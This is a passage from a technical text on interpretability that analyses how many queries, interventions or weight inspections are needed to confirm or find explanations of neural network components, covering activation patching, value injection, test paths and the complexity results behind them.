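If answers were exact, one random query would be enough to check a finished explanation, provided the explanation and the component were both analytic functions. Two different analytic functions agree only on a negligible set of inputs, so the query would expose a mistake with probability 1, even if the explanation had the wrong architecture.

### A bump between the test points

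The ReLU function isn't analytic, because it is exactly zero for all negative numbers and then turns a corner. Sarangi and colleagues show that for ReLU networks no finite list of queries works, even with one input and three hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output). Three such neurons can form a bump:

*B*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − *a*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − *a* − *s*) + ReLU(*x* − *a* − 2*s*).

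This function is zero up to *a*, rises to *s*, returns to zero at *a* + 2*s* and stays there. Suppose a researcher has tested the inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. With *a* = 0.502 and *s* = 0.003, the whole bump lies between 0.50 and 0.51, so all 101 answers are zero, as they would be for a network that always outputs zero. Multiplying the three outgoing weights by 1,000 raises the peak from 0.003 to 3 without changing any answer. Gradients don't help either, because they are also zero at every tested point.

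The network has ten parameters, so 21 random queries would have been enough if its activation function were analytic. Smoothing the function's corners would not alone make it analytic. Sontag describes a one-parameter model whose output is infinitely differentiable but exactly zero beyond a certain point, and no finite list of experiments can distinguish all its parameter values.

If a ReLU network with one input and three hidden neurons has three visible bends, a few queries on each straight stretch confirm its function, because no neuron is left to form a bump elsewhere. A function is harder to confirm when it is simple enough to leave some neurons unused, just as the five pairs of features were harder to confirm when the class allowed a sixth term.

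Random inputs can still show that an explanation is approximately right. For ReLU networks with bounded weights, Sarangi and colleagues prove that the number of inputs needed grows no faster than the number of layers times *q* ln *q*, where *q* is the number of parameters. The number also depends on the acceptable error and the required confidence. Under this standard, a tall bump counts as a small error if it is narrow enough.

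### Answers with limited precision

Sontag's theorem covers tanh networks, but two tanh neurons can form something very close to a bump:

*f*(*x*) = tanh(10,000(*x* − 0.503)) − tanh(10,000(*x* − 0.507)).

At 0.505 this function is almost exactly 2. At each of the 101 tested points it is above zero but below 10<sup>−25</sup>. In theory, 15 random queries distinguish all networks of this kind, which have seven parameters. But a computer using the standard 16 or so digits calculates exactly 0 at all 101 points, so the researcher can't distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero.

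Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, examine how far small errors can spread. They consider a bounded set of weight settings that stays clear of redundant ones, such as those with two identical neurons. For almost any list of 2*P* + 1 queries, where *P* is the number of parameters, they prove that there is some constant *δ* > 0 such that

largest difference on the tested inputs ≥ *δ* × largest difference anywhere in the range.

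If the answers are off by at most *ε* and an explanation fits them perfectly, the explanation is off by at most *ε*/*δ* anywhere in the range.

This is reassuring only if *δ* isn't tiny, and the theorem guarantees only that *δ* is positive. Suppose the permitted settings include the tanh bump above and another twice as high. The two functions differ by 2 at the peak but by less than 10<sup>−25</sup> at each of the 101 points. So *δ* for that list is below 10<sup>−25</sup>, and an error in the sixteenth digit makes the guarantee worthless.

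Better-chosen queries can't always avoid the problem. In *Limitations of Learning Tanh Neural Networks with Finite Precision* (2026), Grohs and Trödler studied rounded answers by filling the input range with many separate bumps of this kind. They found that, for suitable architectures, no method, adaptive or not, can guarantee that its root-mean-square error shrinks faster than 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of queries. Halving the error therefore quadruples the minimum number of queries. This limit applies up to a number of queries that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

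### Swapped neurons and rescaled weights

Even complete knowledge of a network's function does not determine its weights. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, does not change the output. In a ReLU network, neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. In a tanh network, reversing the sign of a neuron's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. The network with 20 tanh neurons therefore has at least 20! × 2<sup>20</sup>, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, settings that compute the same function. Such settings are harmless as rival explanations because they differ only in how the neurons are numbered and in the sign or scale of each activation.

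Mathematicians have worked out when swaps and rescaling are the only changes to the weights that preserve the function. For every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, constructed a network whose function determines its weights, apart from swaps and rescaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) extends this to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide, and shows that such networks fill a whole region of the possible settings. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), Deng, Shen and Xiong prove that, within a broad class of well-behaved transformations, only swaps and positive rescaling preserve the function for every setting of an architecture.

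Some networks can have more freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes two ways to change a network's insides while preserving its function exactly: adding a neuron with any incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* shows that networks can have extra freedom even when none of their neurons can be removed.

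Grohs and Trödler combine earlier results to show that 2*P* + 1 random queries determine all the weights of a tanh network, apart from swaps and sign changes, if the network meets two conditions. Every hidden neuron must have a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons in a layer can have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones. Random weights would meet these conditions with probability 1, but training doesn't choose weights at random. A nearly redundant neuron has almost no effect on the output, so limited precision can hide its weights too.

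### Query counts for ReLU networks

No fixed list of queries works for every ReLU network, but a researcher who chooses each query based on earlier answers can still recover many networks. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes a method. A ReLU network's function is made of flat pieces, and some neuron switches on or off at each border between them. Borders from the first hidden layer are straight, while those from later layers bend where they cross borders from earlier layers. The method searches along random lines for places where the slope changes, then makes more queries nearby to measure each border. It calculates the first layer's weights from the straight borders and later layers' weights from the bends.

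Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries for the first layer to grow as

*n*<sub>in</sub> · *N* · log *n*<sub>1</sub>,

where *n*<sub>in</sub> is the number of inputs, *N* the number of hidden neurons in the whole network and *n*<sub>1</sub> the number in the first layer. About log *n*<sub>1</sub> random lines should cross every first-layer border at least once. Each line crosses a number of borders proportional to *N*, and measuring the border at each crossing takes a number of queries proportional to *n*<sub>in</sub>. For later layers, the number of queries can be proportional to the number of weights if the borders are well placed.

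In their experiments, the method recovered first-layer weights very accurately in networks with two or more hidden layers, including networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The number of queries grew in proportion to the first layer's width. In the second layer, the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. For instance, if one neuron is always off when another is on, a small change in the weight between them does not affect the output, so no query can determine that weight exactly.

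These results are consistent with the bump argument. The method finds the borders that its lines cross, and Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that borders enclosing a limited region may be harder to find. Recovering the weights of a hundred neurons doesn't rule out a few more that form a narrow bump elsewhere. Adding noise to the outputs also makes the method fail.

Gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor of roughly the number of inputs. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one layer of *h* ReLU neurons and no biases. Along a random line, the gradient changes only where a neuron switches on or off, and the change gives that neuron's weights, apart from a sign. Their method finds each change by binary search, then solves a set of equations for the signs. With high probability, it recovers the function in a number of queries that grows as *h* log *h*, regardless of the number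 of inputs. The neurons' incoming weight vectors must be linearly independent, so the network can't have more neurons than inputs.

With 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a small image) and 100 neurons, the network has 78,500 weights. If each query returns only an output, it gives one number, so a researcher needs tens of thousands of queries. If it also returns the gradient, it gives 785 numbers, which lowers the minimum to about 100 queries. Milli and colleagues also tried training a new model to match the observed gradients. On two standard image collections, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training it to match outputs.

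In some networks, seeing the activations of every hidden layer reduces the number of queries even further. If the activation function never gives the same output for two different sums, as with tanh, a researcher can compute each neuron's weighted sum from its activation. Each neuron can then be treated as an affine component with known inputs and outputs. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for almost all weight settings, one more random query than the width of the widest layer is enough, counting the input as a layer. For the network with 20 tanh neurons, that is 21 queries instead of 483.

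### From weights to an explanation

Real-valued answers can reveal more about internal steps than yes-or-no answers. When features 2, 5 and 7 were either on or off, no number of input–output tests could show the order in which the component combined them. For a tanh network with a known architecture and no redundant neurons, exact outputs determine the weights. A researcher who doesn't know the architecture can't draw this conclusion, because a larger network might compute the same function with duplicated neurons or neurons that have no effect.

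Someone who has all the weights may still lack an explanation that people can use. Eleven numbers completely describe the threshold neuron that follows "2, 5 and 7" except when all ten features are on, but getting that rule from them takes some calculation. The calculation is harder for 241 weights, and for 124 million it may not produce a short rule.

The same weights may also have more than one explanation. The output neuron, for example, could be either an AND gate or an OR gate, and measuring its weights more precisely wouldn't favour either explanation.

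## Intervening inside the network

No input could show whether the component for features 2, 5 and 7 combines 2 and 5 first or 5 and 7 first. A researcher who can set the intermediate value can find out with one query, by switching on feature 7, leaving the other features off, and forcing the intermediate value to "on". If the component combines 2 and 5 first, it then needs only feature 7, which is on, so it fires. If it combines 5 and 7 first, it still needs feature 2, which is off, so it does not fire.

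### Activation patching

The usual experiment of this kind on language models is activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with three runs of a model. On the first prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model predicts "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. On the second, "The Colosseum is in", it predicts "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the one saved from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions.

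An activation patching experiment can detect only the parts of a network that respond differently to its two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of patching activations into a run on "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate the parts that process the landmark, while those from "Il Colosseo è dentro" help locate the parts that identify the language.

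The direction of copying also affects the result. Suppose a model shows some behaviour on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one, and the behaviour requires two parts, A and B, to work together. Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run changes nothing, because B is still corrupted, but copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run breaks the behaviour. If either part is enough by itself, copying A's clean activation restores the behaviour, and copying its corrupted activation changes nothing. A carries relevant information in both cases, so an unchanged output does not always mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, as *PatchLens* states it does.

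Parts that can replace each other occur in real models. In GPT-2's circuit for identifying indirect objects, switching off one of the main attention heads causes a backup head to partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experiment showed only about 30% of the original part's contribution.

A patch normally affects everything later in the network. Path patching restricts its effect to a single later part, which helps determine whether component A affects the output directly or only through component B. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results in both cases, but a patch restricted to the direct path from A to the output changes the output only if A affects it directly.

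### Value injection queries

Angluin, Aspnes, Chen and Wu studied an exact version of these experiments in *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006). The researcher tries to identify an unknown circuit, meaning a set of gates joined by wires. In a value injection query, the researcher fixes any of the wires to any values, the gates determine the rest, and the researcher sees only the output wire's value. The idea came from genetics, where biologists can suppress a gene or force it to be active. Activation patching is more restricted because its values have to come from another run.

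Two different circuits can compute exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. Circuit 1 computes "*a* or *b*" on its first internal wire and "not both" on its second, and joins them with AND. Circuit 2 computes "*a* and not *b*" on its first wire and "*b* and not *a*" on its second, and joins them with OR.

| Inputs *a*, *b* | Circuit 1: internal wires → output | Circuit 2: internal wires → output |
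|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1, 1, with the first wire fixed to 1 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |

The two circuits give the same output on all four inputs, but the injection in the last row distinguishes them. The injection could also be done as an activation patch, because the first wire is 1 in both circuits when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

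There are 16 possible injections, each of which combines a choice of input with fixing one internal wire, and only four of them give different outputs for the two circuits.

Now suppose the researcher knows how the wires connect, but each of the three gates could compute any of the 16 functions of two on/off inputs. There are 4,096 such circuits, and 168 of them compute XOR, so testing all four inputs still leaves 168 explanations. In 104 of these, the output depends on both internal wires. Twelve injections are enough to identify any of the 104:

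1. Fix the two internal wires to each of their four combinations. The outputs give the table of the last gate.
2. Fix the second internal wire to a value at which the first one affects the output, and try all four inputs. The outputs now reveal the table of the first gate.
3. Do the same for the second gate, with the first internal wire fixed.

In the other 64 circuits, the last gate's output doesn't depend on one of the internal wires, so no experiment that shows only the output can reveal what the gate feeding that wire computes.

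### Which circuits injections can identify

The goal in this work is behavioural equivalence, meaning that the proposed circuit gives the same output as the real one under every possible injection. Two equivalent circuits can still have different wiring. Suppose a component fires when features 2 and 5 are both on, and its last gate is an AND that reads feature 2 and one internal wire. The internal wire could carry "2 and 5" or simply copy feature 5. The wire affects the output only when feature 2 is on, and both versions then carry the same value, so no injection can tell them apart. Reading the wire's value with feature 5 on and feature 2 off would distinguish them.

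*Learning a circuit by injecting values* shows that a circuit's depth and fan-in largely determine how hard it is to learn. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path to the output, and fan-in is the largest number of wires feeding into any one gate.

| Circuits with on/off wires | Result for value injection queries |
|---|---|
| Any gates, constant fan-in, depth proportional to the logarithm of the number of wires | Learnable in polynomial time |
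| AND, OR and NOT gates, any fan-in, constant depth | Learnable in polynomial time |
| AND and OR gates, any fan-in, any depth | Exponentially many experiments required |
| AND and OR gates, fan-in 2, any depth | NP-hard |
| AND and OR gates and at most one threshold gate, any fan-in, bounded depth | NP-hard |

"Polynomial time" means that both the number of queries and the amount of computation grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of wires. The threshold gate in the last row outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs are 1. Neurons resemble threshold gates much more than they resemble ANDs and ORs, so that row is discouraging for applying these results to neural networks.

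Learning a circuit becomes easier if the learner can get, for each wrong circuit it proposes, an injection on which that circuit fails. Circuits of any depth are then learnable in polynomial time if they have constant fan-in, or if they consist of AND, OR and NOT gates. For a trained network, random injections can replace these counterexamples, as random inputs did earlier, and the learned circuit is then probably approximately correct for injections drawn from the same distribution.

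### Test paths

The main difficulty is seeing what an internal wire is doing when only the output is visible. A test path makes the wire's value show up at the output. It is a chain of wires from the wire under study to the output, in which each wire is an input to the gate that sets the next. The researcher leaves the chain free and fixes the other inputs to its gates, called side wires. With suitable side values, a change in the wire under study changes the output. *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2009) compares this to looking at the wire through a microscope.

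The twelve-query search above used two test paths, each with one side wire. When the wiring is unknown, the researcher must also find the paths. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) gives a method that works backwards from the output. Each wire can carry any of *s* values, and *k* is the fan-in.

1. Start with the output wire, whose value is visible.
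2. Find the inputs to the gate behind the wire at the start of the current path. To do this, look for sets of at most *k* wires that settle the output once they are fixed, so that changing up to *k* others makes no difference. The wires that belong to every such set are the inputs that matter on this path.
3. For each of these inputs, look for a setting of the others at which changing it from one value to another changes the output. Fix the others at that setting. This gives a test path that is one wire longer.
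4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no path reveals a new difference between two values of any wire.
5. Set the inputs of each gate to every combination, and use the paths to work out the gate's value each time.

With *n* wires, there are at most about *ns*<sup>2</sup> differences to process, one for each wire and pair of values. Each takes on the order of *n*<sup>2*k*</sup>*s*<sup>2*k*</sup> queries, because the researcher tries every choice of up to 2*k* wires and every way of setting them. Multiplying the two gives a bound on the order of

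*n*<sup>2*k*+1</sup>*s*<sup>2*k*+2</sup>,

which is (*ns*)<sup>O(*k*)</sup>. For small circuits, this is far too pessimistic. The XOR circuits have five wires and a fan-in of two, so the formula gives 200,000 queries, although there are only 243 possible injections. The formula is useful because it doesn't contain the depth, so a circuit may be as deep as it likes.

The 2006 method needed a limit on depth because it tried every setting of the side wires along a path. A path through ten two-input gates has up to ten side wires, and ten on-off wires have 1,024 settings. With 100 gates, the number rises to about 10<sup>30</sup>. It is also 10<sup>30</sup> with ten gates if each wire can take 1,000 values. Building the path one gate at a time avoids trying every setting, but only works if the circuit has no shortcuts.

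### A circuit that conceals a clique

A shortcut directly connects one wire to another that it can also reach through intermediate gates. In a network without shortcuts, each side wire feeds only one gate on the path, so the researcher can choose its value for that gate alone. Shortcuts allow one side wire to feed several gates on the path, and a value that lets a signal through the first may block it at the second.

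Angluin and colleagues show how bad this can get with a circuit based on the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains a group of a given size whose members are all linked to one another. Suppose we want to know whether any ten of 1,000 people all know each other. The circuit has ten selector wires, each of which can carry any of the 1,000 names, and a chain of 45 gates, one for each pair of selectors. The chain starts with some name, and each gate passes it on if its two selected people know each other and otherwise replaces it with a fixed default name.

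The starting name reaches the output only if all ten selected people know one another. To learn that name, a researcher must therefore find such a group, even if they already know what every gate does. There are about 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> possible groups of ten. Every known method for finding these groups, called cliques, has a running time that is a power of the number of people, with an exponent that increases with the size of the group. Computer scientists generally believe this is unavoidable.

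Someone who knows all the gates needs only one query to learn the name once they know the group. The obstacle for them is calculation, which a count of queries doesn't measure.

Angluin and colleagues also extend their method to circuits with some shortcuts. For each wire, they count the other wires that lead to it and feed directly into something after it. If this count never exceeds *b*, (*ns*)<sup>O(*k*+*b*)</sup> queries are enough. In the clique circuit for a group of ten, *b* is 9.

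### Seeing only the output, or every wire

Without injections, learning these circuits appears much harder. Kearns and Valiant showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can learn circuits of logarithmic depth from random inputs and their outputs, even approximately. Angluin and Kharitonov extended such results to cases where the researcher chooses the inputs. With injections, circuits of this depth with constant fan-in can be learned exactly.

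The cryptographic results also concern the amount of calculation needed. There are at most 2<sup>24,000</sup> circuits with 1,000 two-input gates and 1,024 wires, so by the earlier sampling formula, about 1.7 million random inputs are enough for 1% error and 95% confidence. Any such circuit that fits all the answers would meet this standard, but the cryptographic assumptions imply that, as circuits grow, no fast method can reliably find one.

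At the other extreme, a researcher may be able to set wires and read them all. Akutsu and colleagues studied this case for gene networks, in which measurements show the state of every gene. They found that learning the structure is manageable if each gene depends on only a few others, because the researcher can study each gene separately. To study one wire, the researcher fixes all the others and reads it, without needing a test path.

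Suppose a circuit has 1,106 on/off wires and each gate reads at most three of them. Each wire is then a function of at most three of the other 1,105. Damaschke's method finds such a function in 193 queries, so the whole circuit takes at most about 213,000 queries. The test-path formula gives an upper bound of 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for a circuit of this size, though the number actually needed may be far smaller.

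Someone who has a neural network's weights can set and read every value inside it. They can also calculate the result of any injection without running the experiment, but they still have to choose which injections to calculate.

### Experiments that identify a causal graph

Scientists face a similar problem when they want to know which of *N* variables directly cause which others. They can measure all the variables and randomise some of them in each experiment. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, that there are no feedback loops, and that each experiment has enough data to show exactly which variables are independent.

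Randomising a variable cuts it off from its causes. A scientist who randomises *X* but not *Y* can tell whether *X* causes *Y*, but can't distinguish "*Y* causes *X*" from "neither causes the other". A scientist who randomises neither can tell whether they are directly connected, but not always in which direction. Randomising both reveals nothing about the pair. One experiment that randomises only one of the variables and one that randomises neither are enough to determine how any pair is related.

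Each of the *N* variables can be given a different binary number, with experiment *i* randomising the variables whose *i*-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in some digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. Adding one run with nothing randomised brings the total to about log<sub>2</sub> *N* + 1. Eberhardt and colleagues prove that some graphs require this many. For 1,024 variables, 11 experiments are enough, compared with 63 if each experiment can randomise at most 64 variables and 1,023 if each can randomise only one.

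As with explanations of a component, confirming a causal graph can take fewer experiments than finding it. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) compares the two tasks when observational data are already available. Suppose these data show that 1,023 variables form a line in which each is directly connected to its neighbours, and that influence spreads outwards from a single unknown source. Randomising one variable is enough to check a claim that it is the source, because both its neighbours should respond (or its only neighbour, if it is at the end of the line). Finding the source by repeatedly randomising the middle variable of the remaining stretch takes up to nine experiments. The paper proves that its search method never needs more than about log *N* times as many experiments as checking the true graph.

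These numbers don't carry over directly to queries on a neural network. One "experiment" here consists of enough measurements to establish statistical independence, which could be thousands of single runs. The direction of influence is also known in advance in a feed-forward network, because earlier layers affect later ones. The researcher wants to know how much each connection matters and what function each part computes, which a causal graph doesn't show.

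### Noisy answers

Test paths can fail when the gates behave randomly. Suppose a gate encodes an on/off value as two random bits, which are equal if the value is "off" and different if it is "on". Two wires carry one bit each to the output gate, which compares them to recover the value. A test path must fix one wire and leave the other free. The free bit is random whatever the value was, so the output doesn't depend on the value either.

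Angluin and colleagues showed that test paths can miss an effect completely in this way, using a circuit whose wires take four values. They found the same problem with three values. Test paths still work for on/off wires, though they can weaken the effect. On/off circuits with constant fan-in and logarithmic depth can still be learned approximately, with high probability, in polynomial time. For larger sets of values, they proposed a stronger query that applies a chosen function to a wire's value instead of replacing it with a constant.

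A language model's internal calculations are essentially deterministic for a given text, so the result doesn't apply to a single run. But something similar could happen when a researcher averages over many prompts. Two activations that each vary without a clear pattern may together carry information that neither carries alone.

Intervening can also make a small difference easier to detect. In *Spectral Indistinguishability and Learning-Curve Identifiability in Quadratic Networks*, Yang (2026) studies networks whose output is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. The task is to decide which of two known sources supplied the training inputs. The sources differ only in the signs of some weak links between inputs. These links have strength *ε* and form loops of length *r*.

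In the passive experiment, the researcher takes noisy readings of the network's loss at chosen moments during an ordinary training run. The two sources' effects on the loss differ only by order *ε*<sup>*r*</sup>. In the other experiment, the researcher alters the starting weights and reads one noisy number from the gradient, where the difference is of order *ε*. Detecting a difference of size *d* in random noise takes a number of readings proportional to 1/*d*<sup>2</sup>, so the passive experiment needs on the order of *ε*<sup>−2*r*</sup> queries and the one that alters the weights needs on the order of *ε*<sup>−2</sup>. With *ε* = 0.1 and *r* = 5, that is ten billion queries compared with 100, ignoring constants.

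This advantage comes partly from the intervention and partly from the second researcher reading a gradient instead of a loss. At the original starting weights, this gradient reading is the same for both sources, so it would be useless without the intervention. The comparison covers only choosing between two fully specified sources, not finding an unknown one. Someone who could look at the training inputs directly would also need only on the order of *ε*<sup>−2</sup> of them.

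Kratsios, Livieri and Neuman (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Reasoning Probes on Looped Boolean Circuits*, consider a researcher who reads parts of a circuit without intervening on it. The circuit is a tree whose output feeds back into its inputs for another round. A probe, here a small neural network, receives noisy evidence about which gate sits at each of *N* randomly chosen points and estimates the gates everywhere. With high probability, its average error on those points differs from its average error on the whole circuit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√*N*, however large the circuit is.

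This guarantee resembles the sampling bounds for neuron descriptions. It ensures the probe does about as well on points it hasn't read as on points it has, but a probe that does equally badly on both would also satisfy it. Kratsios and colleagues assume that the wiring is known and that the probe's estimates vary smoothly between neighbouring points. Such a probe would be poorly suited to a circuit with one unusual gate among thousands of ordinary ones.

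### Wires and values in a trained network

The theorems about injections assume that the researcher has a list of the wires. In a neural network, the researcher has to decide whether a wire is a neuron, an attention head or a direction in the space of activations, and the results depend on this choice of alignment map. If the wires are neurons, the fan-in *k* is very large. Each neuron in the smallest version of GPT-2 takes 768 inputs, so the test-path formula raises the number of wires to the power 1,537.

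Transformers also have many shortcuts. Each sublayer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input, so nearly every part connects directly to parts that it also affects indirectly. The clique circuit shows that shortcuts can make learning intractable, but it was designed to hide a clique, so shortcuts may not have this effect in trained networks.

The theorems also assume that each wire takes a limited number of values. Angluin and colleagues extend them to real numbers by rounding, provided the gates don't magnify small changes too much. If each gate can at most double an error, an error can grow about a thousandfold along a ten-gate path, so an output accurate to 1% requires roughly 100,000 values per wire. Even with only two inputs per gate, the factor *s*<sup>2*k*+2</sup> is then 10<sup>30</sup>.

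### Internal states that never occur naturally

A value injection query can put a circuit into a state that no input would produce. In the first XOR circuit, the internal wires are never both 0, so the circuit gives the same output on every input whether the last gate is AND or a gate that outputs 1 when the two wires are equal. Fixing both wires to 0 tells these gates apart, since AND outputs 0 and the other gate outputs 1.

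An ordinary activation patch can also produce a combination of wire values that never occurs naturally, even though each value does. The first wire is 0 when *a* and *b* are both 0, and copying that value into a run where both inputs are 1 makes both wires 0. If the circuit had the equality gate, this patch would change the output from 0 to 1, and a researcher might conclude that the first wire normally suppresses the output when the wire is 1. In fact, without intervention, the first wire is 1 whenever the output is 1.

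In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that copying individual activations from one state into another will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural ones fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that every combination of values is possible. For example, if a pair of activations always lies within a circle of radius *r*, taking the first value from a state at the right-hand edge and the second from a state at the top gives a point about 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the circle. They also tested three common ways of intervening on language models and found that all of them moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

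An unnatural state is harmless if the way it differs from natural ones doesn't affect the later layers. It is more worrying when the state activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then change exactly as the researcher's explanation predicts, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues built small examples of this. They also modified a method for finding directions to patch so that the patched activations stay closer to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the modified method reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the interventions less accurate.

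Researchers can also check for unnatural states after patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, records a part's ordinary activations and measures how far a patched activation lies from their average, relative to how much they normally vary. By default, it flags any distance above 2. If ordinary activations follow a bell curve, this limit is sensible for a part that outputs a single number, since about 5% of them would exceed it. For a part that outputs ten numbers, about 95% would exceed it, so the limit has to rise with the number of dimensions for a flag to be informative.

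## Reading the weights

In principle, someone who has a network's weights needs no queries at all, given three premises:

1. The researcher knows how the component's parts connect and what every weight is.
2. These facts determine the component's output on every input, through a calculation that the researcher can carry out.
3. Every explanation in the class predicts an output for every input.

Any explanation that makes a wrong prediction therefore conflicts with facts the researcher already has. If the class contains the right explanation, and every two explanations in it differ on at least one prediction, only the right one is left before the first query.

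A researcher who has the weights still has to work out which explanation fits the component. Calculating an output from the weights takes about as much work as running the component once, so calculating all 2<sup>*n*</sup> outputs takes about as long as making 2<sup>*n*</sup> queries. The weights save time only if the researcher can use them to identify the explanation without calculating every output.

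### Questions about one neuron

Without reading the weights, it takes 1.1 quadrillion queries to confirm that a threshold neuron with 50 on/off features never fires. A researcher who has the weights can instead add up the positive ones, plus the bias if there is one. This sum is the highest total any input can produce, so if it doesn't exceed the threshold, the neuron never fires.

A researcher who can read the weights needs only four sums to check whether a threshold neuron with ten features follows the rule "2, 5 and 7", while checking from outside takes 512 queries. The first sum is the lowest total with all three features on, which is their weights plus any negative weights among the other seven, and it must exceed the threshold. The other three are the highest totals with feature 2 off, with 5 off and with 7 off, and none of them may exceed the threshold. The earlier neuron breaks this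 rule only when all ten features are on. Its first sum is 23, below the threshold of 23.5, so the researcher finds the exception without trying any input.

These shortcuts work because each feature changes the total by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features. The researcher can therefore find the most extreme input one feature at a time.

Other questions about the same neuron can be much harder. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study models that transform each input separately and add up the results. Many people consider these models easy to interpret, and a threshold neuron is one of the simplest examples. The paper proves that when each input has only a few possible values, deciding whether a model ignores a particular input is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve every NP problem quickly.

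To see why, suppose feature 1 has a weight of 1, the other weights are positive whole numbers and the threshold is 1,000.5. Feature 1 affects the output only if some group of the other weights adds up to exactly 1,000. Finding such a group is a well-known NP-complete problem.

The difficulty disappears if the inputs vary continuously and the transformations are standard smooth curves. The total can then take every value between its minimum and maximum. So if the output ever changes, every input that affects the total also affects the output for some setting of the other inputs. For most of the other questions Bassan and colleagues studied, continuous inputs never make the task easier and often make it harder.

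Less precise weights can also help. If a neuron has 768 on/off inputs and every weight is a whole number from −128 to 127, there are at most 98,305 possible totals. A computer can go through the inputs one by one and list the reachable totals in about 75 million steps. Bassan and colleagues show that limited precision also makes it feasible to count how often an output stays the same when some inputs are fixed and the rest vary.

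### One more layer

If the neuron's inputs come from other neurons, a highest total below the threshold still means that it never fires. But a highest total above the threshold doesn't guarantee that it can fire, because the earlier neurons may never produce the necessary combination of values.

With one hidden layer of threshold neurons, deciding whether the output ever fires is as hard as satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. A satisfiability problem lists conditions such as "1 or 2 or not 3" and asks whether some setting of the features meets them all. The corresponding network has one hidden neuron for each condition. A feature's weight is +1 if it appears in the condition without "not", −1 if it appears with "not" and 0 if it doesn't appear. The neuron's threshold is ½ minus the number of "nots" in its condition.

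| Condition | Weights on features 1, 2 and 3 | Threshold | The only setting on which the neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 or 3 | +1, +1, +1 | ½ | all off |
| 1 or not 2 or 3 | +1, −1, +1 | −½ | only 2 on |
| not 1 or not 2 or not 3 | −1, −1, −1 | −2½ | all on |

The output neuron gives each hidden neuron a weight of 1 and has a threshold of 2½, so it fires only when all three conditions hold. In this example, it fires on five of the eight settings. The same construction works for thousands of conditions on hundreds of features, and a fast way to tell whether such networks ever fire would solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Since every weight is +1, −1 or 0, lowering the precision of the weights doesn't make the problem easier.

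Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, prove that three hidden ReLU neurons are already enough to make the question NP-hard. Their network fires if a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let *S* be the sum of the numbers that an input selects, and *H* half the sum of the whole list, which we can assume is a whole number. Apart from scaling, two of the hidden neurons compute ReLU(*S* − *H*) and ReLU(*H* − *S*), and the third supplies a 1. The output is

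1 − ReLU(*S* − *H*) − ReLU(*H* − *S*),

which is positive only when *S* equals *H*. This proof needs large numbers, because for small ones a computer can list the reachable sums. Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the researcher would only have to check whether any of the combined weights is positive.

Checking other explanations can involve the same problem. If *f* is the network's function and *g* is an explanation written as a network, the two agree on every input exactly when ReLU(*f* − *g*) + ReLU(*g* − *f*) is always zero, so a quick way to recognise networks that never fire would also be a quick way to check any explanation of this kind.

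NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Satisfiability solvers routinely handle large practical problems, and a trained network may be far easier to analyse than one built to encode a puzzle.

### Finding a circuit

Searching for a circuit raises similar problems. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies feed-forward networks whose weights are known. In the paper, a set of neurons is a sufficient circuit if running it alone gives the same output as running the whole network.

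| Task | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
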